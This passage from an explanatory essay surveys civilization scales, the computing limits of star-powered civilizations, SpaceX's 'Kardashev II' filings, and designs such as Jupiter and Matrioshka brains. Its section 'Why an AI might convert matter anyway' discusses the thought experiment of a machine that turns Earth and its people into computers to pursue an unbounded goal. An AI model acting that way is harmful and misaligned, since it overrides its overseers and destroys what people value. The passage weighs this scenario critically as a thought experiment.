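Here log₁₀ *P* is the power to which 10 must be raised to give *P*, so log₁₀ of 10¹⁶ is 16. Humanity's energy use in 2024 averaged about 2.0 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.30, so *K* is 0.73. The Sun gives off 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, whose logarithm is 26.58, so a civilization that used all of it would have a *K* of 2.06. Kardashev's own Type I has a *K* of 0.66, and his Type III has a *K* of 3.16.

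Each tenth of a point in *K* means ten times as much power, so humanity, at 0.73, uses only 0.2 percent of the power Type 1.0 requires. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) describes 0.73 as roughly three-quarters of the way to commanding the energy of a planet, which is true only of the logarithm. At Kardashev's growth rate of 1 percent a year, a tenfold increase in power takes about 230 years, so humanity would need more than 600 years to reach 1.0 and about 2,900 to reach 2.0. Between 1800 and 2015, as industry spread, *K* rose only from 0.58 to 0.72.

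### How much computing each type could support

Sharma's paper converts the Kardashev types into amounts of computing with a simple formula:

*C* = *f* × *P* × *η*

*P* is the civilization's power in watts, *f* is the fraction it spends on machine thinking, and *η* (eta) is the number of operations its computers perform per joule. Sharma counts operations in FLOPs and sets *η* at 10¹² FLOP per joule for 2026. Chip makers advertise higher figures, such as about 4 × 10¹² for Nvidia's B200 with 16-bit numbers, but real workloads lose energy to cooling, memory and idle time.

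Sharma divides the results by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, an estimate of the computing done by one human brain, to make them easier to picture. The figures in the table are for civilizations that spend all their power on computing. The last column is for perfect irreversible chips at room temperature instead of the chips of 2026, based on the figure of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule that Davidson and colleagues derived from the Landauer limit.

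| Civilization | Power (watts) | FLOP per second, 2026 chips | Brain-equivalents, 2026 chips | Brain-equivalents, Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth in 2025 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Type I | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 3.8 × 10²² | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ | 4 × 10³³ | 1 × 10⁴¹ |

The brain-equivalent is a rough unit. Sharma gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for most of the paper and extends it to 10¹⁸ when discussing uncertainty. The low end counts only the signals that cross synapses. Including the processing in a neuron's input branches raises the estimate, and including slower chemical signals raises it further. Sharma treats the counts of brains as accurate to within a factor of ten, or a factor of 30 to 100 when other uncertain quantities are included, and does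 not claim that 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would reproduce a mind. These errors are small compared with the step from Type I to Type II, which multiplies computing by nearly 40 billion.

They matter more for the present. Data centers used about 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024, and Sharma guesses that AI accounted for between 5 and 30 percent of their computing, which comes to between 100,000 and 10 million brain-equivalents. Sharma concludes that how much energy a society allots to computing and who gets to use the result are what matter, and that physical capacity is not the binding constraint. This is convincing for a Type I civilization. With only 1 percent of its power and the chips of 2026, it could supply one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people, and a Type II civilization could supply 38 billion per person.

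The conclusion is less secure for the Earth today. If humanity spent all its energy on computing with current chips, it would get about 2 billion brain-equivalents, a quarter of the number of people alive. Human brains run on about 20 watts each, which adds up to less than 1 percent of the world's energy use. One brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people would take five times the world's energy, or half the world's energy with chips ten times as efficient. Until chips are much more than ten times as efficient, energy is a real constraint.

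A civilization's Kardashev type is a poor guide to how much computing it can do, as the Landauer column shows. A Type II civilization with perfect irreversible chips would do about 30 million times as much computing as one with 2026 chips, though both would have the same *K*. Sharma quotes the limit in bit operations and warns against comparing it directly with FLOPs. Doing so would inflate the gain about tenfold. Reversible computers could make the difference between civilizations with the same *K* even larger.

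Even at the Landauer limit, a Type I civilization would do about a thousandth as much computing as a Type II civilization using 2026 hardware, so more efficient chips would not make up for lacking the full energy output of a star.

### Types IV and V and the missing last rung

Kardashev stopped at Type III. *The Search for Technosignatures* adds a Type 0 and a Type IV to his table, and other writers have gone further, without agreeing on what the new types mean. Sagan's formula, continued past Type III, puts Type 4.0 at 10⁴⁶ watts and the output of all the stars in the observable universe, about 10⁴⁸ watts, at 4.2. The physicist Michio Kaku describes Type IV as a civilization that draws on energy from outside galaxies, such as dark energy. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin redefined the types by mastery of a planet, a solar system or a galaxy, and wondered about a Type IV that dominated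 the universe. The cosmologist John Barrow imagined Types IV, V and VI that could rearrange galaxies, clusters of galaxies and still larger structures.

By the formula, a Type 5.0 civilization would use 10⁵⁶ watts, a hundred million times the light output of all the stars. The universe's energy supply doesn't strictly rule this out. Lloyd's rough values for the density and size of the universe imply that it contains nearly 10⁶⁸ joules, counting all its mass as energy. A civilization that could use all of it could run at Type 5.0 for about 25,000 years.

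The example shows why an energy scale has no final level. Power is a rate, so a civilization can climb the scale by burning its fuel faster and drop back when the fuel runs out. The formula gives a value of *K* for any power, however high, so any ceiling would come from how much energy the universe contains and how fast a civilization could use it. Calling a civilization Type II or Type IV therefore doesn't imply anything about whether its growth has a limit.

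An AI at the endpoint stage might have a lower *K* than it had on the way there. Once it had mastered physics, it could switch to cold, nearly reversible computers and save its fuel for later. A Type II civilization, which uses the whole output of its star, would then outrank the AI even if it wasted all that energy.

### "Kardashev II" as a company goal

In 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX began to use the term in official documents. On January 30 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US satellite communications, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) repeats the company's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". A footnote explains the scale and cites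 Kardashev's paper.

In early February SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. Telecompetitor found the same sentence about a first step in Musk's memo on the deal. In the announcement, Musk also describes the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). That goes well beyond Kardashev's Type II, which requires a civilization to use a star's energy but not to turn it into a mind.

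The term "Kardashev Type II" reached investors in June through SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its stock market listing. The glossary defines it as a civilization that harnesses the full energy output of its star to power "unprecedented growth" and sustain its existence. Phillips (2026) reports in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents* that SpaceX declares Type II to be its goal in the filing. The plan includes factories on the Moon and a network of AI satellites on the scale of a petawatt (10¹⁵ watts). SpaceX expects to begin deploying the satellites as early as 2028, but admits that the plan relies on technologies that do not yet exist.

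These plans are tiny next to the output of the Sun. In the memo, Musk assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, so a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts. He sees a path to launching one terawatt (10¹² watts) a year from Earth, which SpaceX also gives as the long-term goal of Terafab, its chip manufacturing project. At a constant terawatt a year, reaching the Sun's output would take 3.8 × 10¹⁴ years, more than 25,000 times the age of the universe. Adding a petawatt to humanity's power would raise *K* from 0.73 to 0.90.

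Exponential growth makes the goal look less absurd. If the total started at one terawatt and doubled every ten years, it would match the Sun's power output in about 480 years. Nobody knows whether such growth is possible, and it would require factories in space that build more factories. "First step" is a fair description, as long as readers know how much further there is to go.

### Sagan's letters for information

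Sagan thought energy alone was a poor summary of a civilization, so he added a letter for the amount of information it holds. A stands for 10⁶ bits, and each later letter stands for ten times as many as the one before. He started at 10⁶ bits because every known human society had more than that. In 1973 he rated humanity as 0.7 H. The letter was slightly low, since H means 10¹³ bits and he had estimated humanity's information at 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵, which would be I or J.

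The energy and information parts of the rating can change independently. The world's digital data reached about 2 × 10²³ bytes in 2024, according to Sharma, which is over 10²⁴ bits, or class S. By this measure, humanity has risen about ten letters since 1973, while its energy rating has gone from 0.7 to 0.73. But much of the new data is copies and raw video, and Sagan was interested in unique information, so the real rise is smaller.

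Sagan guessed that the first civilization humanity met might be somewhere between 1.5 J and 1.8 K. A civilization that spanned a galaxy might be 3 Q, and a federation of galaxies 4 Z. He doubted that anyone had reached Z, because the universe is not old enough for such distant societies to have pooled their knowledge.

Class Z is 10³¹ bits, and it is the last class only because the alphabet ends there. Lloyd's one-liter laptop could store about twice as much as Sagan's federation of galaxies, although storing bits is not the same as learning. The Bekenstein bound limits the memory of a civilization confined to one region, but that limit is far above Z.

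### Barrow's scale of control over small things

Barrow ranked civilizations in the opposite direction from Kardashev in his 1998 book *Impossibility*. He had noticed that humans find it cheaper to extend their control to smaller and smaller things than to larger and larger ones. His scale therefore measures the smallest structure a civilization can manipulate. Vidal gives the levels and approximate sizes as follows:

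| Level | What the civilization can manipulate | Size (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| BI | Objects about as big as its members | 1 |
| BII | Genes | 10⁻⁷ |
| BIII | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ |
| BIV | Individual atoms | 10⁻¹¹ |
| BV | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| BVI | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| BΩ | The structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ |

Barrow put present humanity at about BIV, since it has just begun to build things from individual atoms.

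Barrow's scale, unlike Kardashev's, has a physical reason to end at its last level, BΩ. A civilization at that level manipulates structures close to the Planck length, at which physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down. If nothing smaller exists to manipulate, a civilization cannot go further. Of all the levels on these scales, BΩ comes closest to the final stage's requirement that physical law be fully exploited.

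The match is imperfect, partly because "manipulate" is vague. Physicists were splitting nuclei in reactors by 1942, decades before IBM researchers positioned single atoms in 1989, so manipulating smaller things is not always harder. Splitting a nucleus also takes far less control than assembling nuclei to a design. A civilization might likewise bend space and time crudely while much of physics remained unknown to it.

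Another doubt concerns the largest gap on the scale, the 17 orders of magnitude between BVI and BΩ, where nobody has found any structure. Vidal argues that there is more to explore in small things than in large ones, since the Planck length is 35 orders of magnitude below one meter, while the edge of the observable universe is fewer than 27 above it. But about half of that downward range may be empty.

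A recent blog post, *When Physics Becomes Software*, extends Barrow's idea into a seven-level "Reality Control Scale". Level 1 is complete control of molecules, which according to the post would be enough to turn whole star systems into computers, and Level 7 is rewriting the laws of nature. Most of the upper levels depend on physics that nobody knows to be possible, and the post describes Level 7 as possibly "pure fantasy".

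### Vidal's combination of the two

A civilization's energy use and fineness of control can advance separately, so Vidal plots them on two axes and labels each civilization with its level on both. A KII-BΩ civilization uses the power of a star and manipulates space and time. The galaxy of office PCs in the first section could be KIII but no higher than BIV, because it would use a great deal of energy with only moderately fine control.

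The scales are not fully independent. *The Search for Technosignatures* points out that manipulating very small things can take a lot of energy, as in particle accelerators, so a civilization may have to advance on both scales together. Vidal notes that human technology has become steadily more efficient while total energy use has kept rising. He argues that efficiency does not stop a civilization from using more energy where it is plentiful.

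Vidal used the combined scale to propose that astronomers could look for KII-BΩ civilizations, which might feed stars to black holes for energy. He argued that black holes would attract any advanced civilization, whatever its aims, because they are the densest objects in the universe and could serve as power sources, telescopes, laboratories or computers. Gas spiraling into a rotating black hole can release up to about 50 times as much energy as the same gas would by nuclear fusion in a star. Astronomers already know of systems that look like a star being fed to a black hole, called X-ray binaries. Vidal counted 18 in which a black hole was pulling gas from a companion star, and suggested that some of them might be artificial.

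Physicists can explain X-ray binaries without invoking engineering, and Vidal accepts that all of them may be natural. He proposes two kinds of evidence for engineering. One is a sign that something is regulating the flow of gas. The other is a black hole lighter than about three Suns, because dying stars were thought to leave neutron stars below that mass. The second test is weak, since merging neutron stars could probably make a light black hole too.

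In his computing argument, Vidal cites Lloyd for the idea that the ultimate computer is a black hole, but by Lloyd's own figures a black hole is no faster than the one-liter laptop of the same mass and has far less memory.

The two axes together are better for naming the final stage than either one alone. BΩ roughly covers mastery of physical law, and a high K suggests access to a lot of matter, since matter is the source of the energy. But a KIII-BΩ civilization might use its galaxy for something other than computing. Vidal also mentions a KΩ civilization, his label for physicist Frank Tipler's vision of a civilization with enormous computing power. This label adds a final level to the energy axis that Kardashev did not include.

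### The transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart thinks that advanced civilizations in general will move along Barrow's scale and largely stop advancing along Kardashev's, an idea he calls the transcension hypothesis. Kardashev had similarly suggested in 1980 that a very advanced civilization might gain nothing from spreading through space and might study the microscopic world or black holes instead.

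The argument starts from the trend that each generation of computers does the same work with less space, time, energy and matter. Smart calls this STEM compression, after the four initials, and expects it to continue because doing more with less is an advantage at every stage. Vidal adds that small devices take fewer resources to build, test and control than large ones, and avoid the long delays of projects spread across light-years. Vidal sees no reason for progress to slow before the Planck scale, and cites Lloyd's extrapolation of Moore's law, which reaches the maximum density of computing in 2205.

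If that is right, the most advanced minds end up in computers so dense that they are black holes, or something close to them. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes Smart's motto for this future, "Our destiny is density." Smart offers it as a solution to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations in such an old and large universe. On his account, the others exist, but they are hidden because outsiders cannot see into a black hole.

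A civilization of this kind would fully exploit physical law, but it would meet only one of the two conditions for the final stage, because it would leave nearly all the planets and stars as they were instead of turning them into computation. Its growth would also be limited, at least in density, because a region can hold only so much energy before it collapses.

At full speed, Lloyd's laptop would give off about as much power as the Sun. A civilization that ran such dense computers at full speed would be easy to see unless it hid the waste heat or the machines were inside black holes.

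Dense minds would also have a reason to keep collecting matter. Compressing a computer shortens the delays between its parts but does not raise its maximum number of operations per second. Once a civilization had the densest possible computer, it could do more operations per second only by adding mass or building another computer. Smart's trend is a good reason to miniaturize first, but it does not show why a civilization would stop growing after that.

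A still greater difficulty is that the hypothesis can explain an empty sky only if it holds for practically every advanced civilization and every faction within each. Suppose that one group in a thousand civilizations sent out probes that copied themselves. At 1 percent of the speed of light, plus some time for stops, the probes' descendants could cross the galaxy in tens of millions of years. Because the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, a few such groups would have had time to rebuild large parts of it, and infrared telescopes would detect the waste heat. Astronomers searched about 100,000 galaxies in data from NASA's WISE telescope and found none in which a civilization was turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into heat.

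A defender of transcension could answer that going inward is so much better that no civilization ever chooses otherwise, but this would need a strong argument from physics or economics. A trend in the size of computers on one planet does not provide one. The absence of visible expanding civilizations fits the hypothesis, but it fits equally well with advanced civilizations being very rare, which is a simpler explanation because it assumes nothing about what all of them would want.

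## Computronium, Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

In the 1990s, engineers and futurists coined names for the computers an advanced civilization might make by converting matter. Computronium is the material, a Jupiter brain is a planet-sized computer, and a Matrioshka brain is a set of computing shells nested around a star. These names describe what a civilization would build, which measures of energy use and fineness of control don't specify. All of them refer to hardware, regardless of the program it runs.

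### From programmable matter to computronium

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, then at MIT, coined the term "programmable matter". According to Encyc's *Programmable matter*, they meant a mass of tiny computing elements spread through space, each communicating only with its nearest neighbors. They were already building a machine of this kind, the CAM-8, which Toffoli's résumé, *Toffoli vita* (2021), dates to 1987–1993. The word "computronium" was in print by August 1991, when the journal *Science* ran an article headlined "Speculating in Precious Computronium".

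In nature, things affect only their immediate surroundings, and the microscopic laws can run backwards. *Crystalline Computation* (Margolus, 1999) argues that hardware with the same two features could in principle fit more logic operations into a given space and time than any other kind. One of its examples is a checkerboard in which every square holds a 0 or a 1. The machine updates the black squares and the white squares in turn, and it flips a square only if exactly two of its four neighbors hold a 1. Those neighbors stay fixed during the step, so repeating the step restores the earlier pattern. The machine never erases anything, so it avoids the Landauer limit.

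Margolus used "computronium" for a crystal of identical elements like these. In the passage, which Leitl (1998) quoted on a mailing list, he predicted that a small chunk with molecule-sized elements would outperform all the world's computers of the time combined. He did not expect it to be a quantum computer, because he thought keeping a large machine in a superposition would be too hard.

Leitl was answering a reader who took "computronium" to mean matter optimized for computing, and that sense stuck. The word now means matter arranged as the best possible computer for its quantity. This definition no longer requires a crystal, but it does require that no better arrangement exist, which makes computronium much harder to recognize. An engineer could identify Margolus's material by its layout, but knowing that an arrangement is the best possible takes something close to the law condition.

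### The best matter depends on the task

Denser matter can store more information. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, estimates that ordinary molecular matter could hold about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimeter, at around ten atoms per bit. The crushed matter of a white dwarf might hold up to 10²⁹ bits in the same volume if one isotope of carbon stood for 0 and another for 1, though it is less clear that such matter could do any processing. For nuclear matter, the material of neutron stars, the upper bound is nearer 10³⁸ than the 10⁴⁰ Sandberg gives, because he overstates its density several hundredfold. Nobody knows whether nuclear matter can hold a stable pattern.

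Molecules can change state at most about 10¹⁵ times a second, because beyond that rate each change involves more energy than the bonds can withstand. Nuclear reactions take about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so a nuclear computer might run about 250 million times as fast as a molecular one.

Heat complicates the choice. Even at the Landauer limit, a cubic centimeter of molecular hardware that held 10¹² bits and erased each of them 10¹⁵ times a second at room temperature would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporize. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a sphere of quantum-dot logic, a kind of very small electronic circuit, that cools only through its surface. At full speed, the sphere would melt if its radius were more than about 470 meters. At 3 percent of full speed, it would produce a thousandth as much heat per cubic meter, so its radius could be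 470 kilometers. The larger sphere would do about 30 million times as many operations in total, although each kilogram would do only 3 percent as many.

If matter is scarce, then, the best computronium is fast hardware in small pieces. If cooling is scarce, it is slow hardware in bulk.

### Where "Jupiter brain" came from

The term "Jupiter brain" dates from the early 1990s and the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical human enhancement. By the end of the decade, they were no longer sure who had coined it. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, thought it went back to Keith Henson, who had proposed turning the mass of Jupiter into computers that would run copies of himself. Robert Bradbury (1999) replied in the same thread that Henson claimed no ownership of the idea and that the likely source was another member, Perry Metzger. Sandberg's paper, dated four months later,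 also credits Metzger.

Sandberg has since admitted that the name "Jupiter brain" is a little misleading, because the object may be nowhere near the size of Jupiter and need not resemble a brain. It could house one enormous intellect, a society of software minds, or ordinary simulations.

### What limits a planet-sized computer

Sandberg's 1999 paper considers how density and speed limit the parts of a computer, and how weight, heat and the delays between parts limit the whole.

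A solid ball of diamond would start to crush its own center at a radius of about 9,760 kilometers, one and a half times Earth's. Halving the density doubles the maximum radius. By the same formula, a body as big as Jupiter could have only half the density of water and little more than a third of Jupiter's mass. A computer that used all of Jupiter in a single ball would therefore need more than chemical bonds to hold it up. Sandberg suggests spinning it, charging its parts so they repel each other, or supporting it with streams of magnetic pellets that push outward on the structure as they change direction.

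Heat is a tighter limit. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If it produces *P* watts per cubic meter and can survive a temperature of *T*, its radius can be at most:

*r* = 3σ*T*⁴ / *P*

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 1,000 K, a sphere that produced one watt per cubic meter could have a radius of up to 170 kilometers. A human brain produces about 14,000 watts per cubic meter, which would limit the radius to 12 meters.

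Pumped coolant and large external radiators would allow a bigger machine, but the pipes take up room. In Sandberg's later model of a one-kilometer sphere of quantum dots, running at full speed requires so many cooling pipes that well under 1 percent of the sphere is left for computing. At 3 percent of full speed, that share rises to 86 percent.

To measure delays, Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time its parts take to complete one step. The ratio is about 1 for the human brain, about 3 for the Internet, and less than a hundredth for a 1999 microprocessor. A high ratio means that each part completes many steps while waiting for signals from the others.

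### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg then sketches three machines. Zeus, his Jupiter brain, is a sphere of nearly solid diamond-like material with 1.8 times the Earth's mass and a radius of 9,000 kilometers, about an eighth of Jupiter's. A shield protects it from radiation and carries its radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

Zeus consists of nodes 0.3 millimeters across, each a small computer with its own memory. Light crosses a node in one picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), the time its circuits take to switch. Each node has links to about 100 others. Most links run to nearby nodes, but one in 100 runs to a remote part of the machine.

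These few long links take up nearly all the space. Each one joins two nodes, so there is half a long link per node. A long link averages 12,000 kilometers in length and has a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square meters, so its volume is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic meters. Half of that is about 2,200 times the volume of a node. Connections therefore fill more than 99.9 percent of Zeus, and the nodes form a layer 1,350 meters thick around the outside, like the cortex of a brain.

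The paper gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes and up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second. These numbers do not fit the rest of the design, which has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. If each node is one processor taking one step per picosecond, the total is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. It could be much higher, since Sandberg expects every node to contain many processors.

Zeus runs at 4 K, barely warmer than the space around it, so it can radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. That is enough for 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures per second, or about one for every 200 million operations. Sending signals between nodes uses some of the same energy. Zeus is therefore possible only if its computing is almost perfectly reversible.

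Uranos is a swarm of solar collectors and computers around the Sun at the Earth's distance, one astronomical unit (AU). Chronos is a ball of quark matter, a hypothetical substance denser than a neutron star. Its builders make it by steering the stars of a cluster into one another. The delays in the table are average one-way times between two points on the surface.

| Design | Radius | Temperature | Bit erasures per second | Signal delay |
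|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 9,000 km | 4 K | 2.6 × 10³² | 0.04 seconds |
| Uranos | 1 AU | 395 K | 8 × 10⁴⁵ | 11 minutes |
| Chronos | 100 km | 10⁹ K | 7 × 10⁵³ | 0.0004 seconds |

Uranos can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus because it has a star's power and an enormous surface to radiate heat. Sandberg suggests combining the two by placing Zeus-like bodies in the cold outside the swarm to serve as archives.

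Chronos is much less plausible. It contains about 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, and that much matter would normally collapse into a black hole at any radius below 740,000 kilometers. Chronos has a radius more than 7,000 times smaller than that, and Sandberg relies on extreme rotation to prevent its collapse. He concedes that even if it worked, its performance might not justify building it.

### Does the speed of light favor small computers?

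Jupiter is about 143,000 kilometers across, so a signal takes 0.48 seconds to cross it at the speed of light. A processor that completes one step per picosecond would complete 480 billion steps before a message arrived from the far side. Critics of Jupiter brains conclude that a computer should be as small as possible, and that a planet-sized one would be worse than a machine billions of times smaller.

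The delay does rule out a planet-sized computer that works as a single fast unit. According to Sandberg's blog post, the parts can stay synchronized only if the computer's radius is no more than half the distance light travels in one step. With steps of a nanosecond, the maximum radius is 15 centimeters. A machine the size of Jupiter could take only about two synchronized steps a second.

But a Jupiter-sized computer could run any job that suits a compact machine just as quickly in one compact region, while its other regions did something else. The speed of light only limits how much distant parts can help with the same job. Jobs that split into independent pieces, such as testing a vast number of designs, would hardly slow down.

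The delay does not rule out a single mind of that size either. Human brains work on several timescales, with fast local processes handling most perception and movement while slower ones supervise. Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be spread over 30,000 kilometers before the delays started to slow it down. Jupiter is almost five times as wide, so a mind that size would have to think more slowly than a person, though its local parts could be very fast.

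Wiring is a better reason to stay small. In a design like Zeus, long links get longer on average as the machine grows, so each node needs more wire. At a radius of 4 kilometers, wires and nodes would take up equal amounts of space. Far above that size, a tenfold increase in radius requires a thousand times as much material but makes room for only about a hundred times as many nodes. An AI could reduce the wiring by using fewer long links, but the machine would then behave more like a collection of separate computers.

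Sandberg concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer is hard to build and that asteroid-sized ones are far easier. He expects any planet-sized system to be either reversible or mostly storage, because processors tend to be "hot and small". The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a planet-sized processor than to planet-sized storage.

### Bradbury's nested shells

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (July 1999), Bradbury declared Jupiter brains obsolete. He argued that a body the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that a fairly solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He proposed instead a set of nested computing shells around a star, which he called a Matrioshka brain after Russian nesting dolls. He wanted a memorable name because he had read that an idea needs one to catch on, as black holes did.

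The Matrioshka brain extends the Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined as a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (2004) says he also drew on his training in microbiology, where one organism often lives off what another produces.

In a Matrioshka brain, the innermost shell absorbs sunlight, uses the energy to compute and radiates heat outward. A larger, cooler second shell absorbs that heat, computes with it and radiates it at a lower temperature. A third shell does the same, and in *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain* (2014), a post on a philosopher's blog, the series continues until the last shell is nearly as cold as interstellar space.

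Every shell passes on as much energy as it receives, since otherwise it would heat up without limit. The energy becomes less useful at each stage, because heat can drive a machine only if it flows to somewhere colder. A mailing-list post, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, explains that each shell orbits as close to the star as it can without melting, to keep signal delays short. The shells are therefore made of different materials, from heat-resistant compounds such as titanium carbide to silicon, organic molecules and superconductors. Bradbury called these different computronium materials, each the best for its temperature.

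The size of a shell depends on how cold it is. To radiate the Sun's whole output outward at temperature *T*, it needs a radius of:

*R* = √(*L* / 4πσ*T*⁴)

A shell that radiates the Sun's entire output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, at 300 K has a radius of about 1.7 AU, slightly beyond the orbit of Mars. The radius is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature, so a shell at 30 K must be a hundred times as large, about 170 AU, more than five times as far out as Neptune.

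Erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy at 30 K as at 300 K, so the larger shell can erase ten times as many bits. But it has ten thousand times the area, so the same amount of matter makes a much thinner shell. Sandberg estimates that the solar system has 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of elements heavier than helium outside the Sun. That would make a shell about 10 centimeters thick at 1.7 AU, or a hundredth of a millimeter thick at 170 AU. Signals would take two days to cross the larger shell and half an hour to cross the smaller one.

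Bradbury accepted that growth brings diminishing returns, and in December 1999 he agreed with a reader that a larger Matrioshka brain would think more slowly. In July he had said that the best design depends on the size of the problem, and that a Jupiter brain might be quickest for a limited set of problems. The Matrioshka brain was meant for the largest problems, and he estimated its capacity for thought at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times that of all humanity.

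### Wright's case against nesting

The astronomer Jason Wright has since shown that the shells inside the last one are probably useless for an ideal computer. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, starts from the fact that erasing bits creates entropy, which a computer must get rid of. For a shell at temperature *T* around a star with a surface temperature of *T*ₛ, the maximum number of erasures per second is:

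(4*L* / 3*k* ln 2) × (1/*T* − 1/*T*ₛ)

The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than ordinary heat flow does. A 300 K shell around the Sun could erase about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

Adding a second shell at 1,000 K inside the 300 K shell does not change the total amount of computing. If the star is at 6,000 K, the inner shell contributes an amount proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/6,000. The outer shell now receives radiation at 1,000 K instead of 6,000 K, so its contribution falls to 1/300 − 1/1,000. The 1/1,000 terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/300 − 1/6,000, which is what the outer shell would contribute alone. About a quarter of the computing now happens in the inner shell. The same cancellation occurs with any number of extra shells.

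If the machines that extract energy from the light are imperfect, adding inner shells reduces the total computing. Wright uses a standard efficiency formula for heat engines running at maximum power, 1 − √(*T*cold/*T*hot). With the same temperatures as before, the two shells together would do about 19 percent less computing than the outer shell alone. Bradbury had expected nested shells to use 80 or 90 percent of a star's energy, up from about 30 percent for a single shell. But the 30 percent figure reflects an inefficient converter, since by Wright's calculation a single shell at 300 K could in principle use about 95 percent.

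The exception is a computer that uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit requires, in an amount that does not fall with temperature. Each shell can then reuse almost the same energy. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, would get 3.6 times the star's output in useful work. An unlimited number of shells over that range would get only 5.4 times. Chips in 2026 are inefficient enough to benefit from this.

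A Matrioshka brain is therefore a sensible design for a civilization with a star's energy and mediocre computers. An AI that met the law condition would have better computers and could leave out the inner shells. Reversible computing does not obviously justify the nested design, because a reversible machine must still get rid of the entropy from its errors, and the same formula governs how fast it can do so. Wright warns that unforeseeable practical constraints might change these conclusions.

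Wright's results also weaken the case for using a lot of matter. Once a shell surrounds the star, doubling the shell's mass and area makes it larger and cooler but raises the rate of computing by only about 20 percent. Doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass. Wright therefore expects builders to prefer small, hot shells. An AI powered by one star could leave many planets alone and lose little computing speed, although it would have less memory.

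### Why an AI might convert matter anyway

An AI might still use up a planet for an extra 20 percent if it had no other use for the planet. The standard example, usually credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, is a machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. More hardware would let the machine search for a proof faster, so it turns the Earth, and eventually the solar system, into computers. It converts people and oceans too, without hostility, because they are made of atoms and its goal gives no value to leaving those atoms where they are.

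Finding a proof might not stop the machine. It could never be absolutely certain that the proof had no mistake or that its memory of the proof was sound. If its only goal were to be right, it would have a reason to build another computer and check again, even if this only reduced the chance of error from one in 10²⁰ to one in 10²¹.

The hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, without astronomical amounts of hardware. This counts against the story's assumption that such a problem might need that much. The proof is weak evidence about the machine's incentives, because no AI in 2026 could take planets apart, whatever its goals.

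The more doubtful assumption is that the machine would value nothing else. If it gave even slight weight to keeping Earth intact, or weighed the resources needed for more hardware against the benefit, it would stop once further checking became nearly worthless. This applies to tasks such as proving a theorem, which can be finished for all practical purposes. Computing as many digits of pi as possible has no such end point, so even a machine that weighed resources against benefits might keep expanding if each new computer was worth the resources used to build it.

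An AI might also want hydrogen as fuel for fusion, and bulk material for memory, shielding or radiators. Sandberg points out that an advanced civilization might do without stars and run on fusion in the cold space between them. Competition could have the same effect as a boundless goal. Sandberg argues that when parts of a civilization compete for resources, each has an incentive to expand, and their expansion creates new demands until they fill the available space. The matter condition could then come about even if no single AI wanted it.

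### Hedonium and utilitronium

Some names for converted matter describe its purpose. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for its quantity. Utilitronium is matter arranged to produce as much utility as possible, where utility is whatever is good under a given theory of value. If pleasure is the only good, utilitronium and hedonium are the same thing. If satisfying preferences or gaining knowledge is what matters, the best arrangement would probably be different.

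If pleasure is a kind of computation, computronium could become hedonium by running the right program. Two planets of computronium might then differ only in their software, with one producing pleasure and the other factoring large numbers. If pleasure instead depends on some physical feature of living brains, no program would be enough, and hedonium might have to be a kind of tissue that is poor at computing.

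Hedonium must feel something, but it does not have to be intelligent. A planet of it might consist of countless minds no more intelligent than a mouse, each repeating the same moment of enjoyment. A superintelligence might build such a planet without being part of it.

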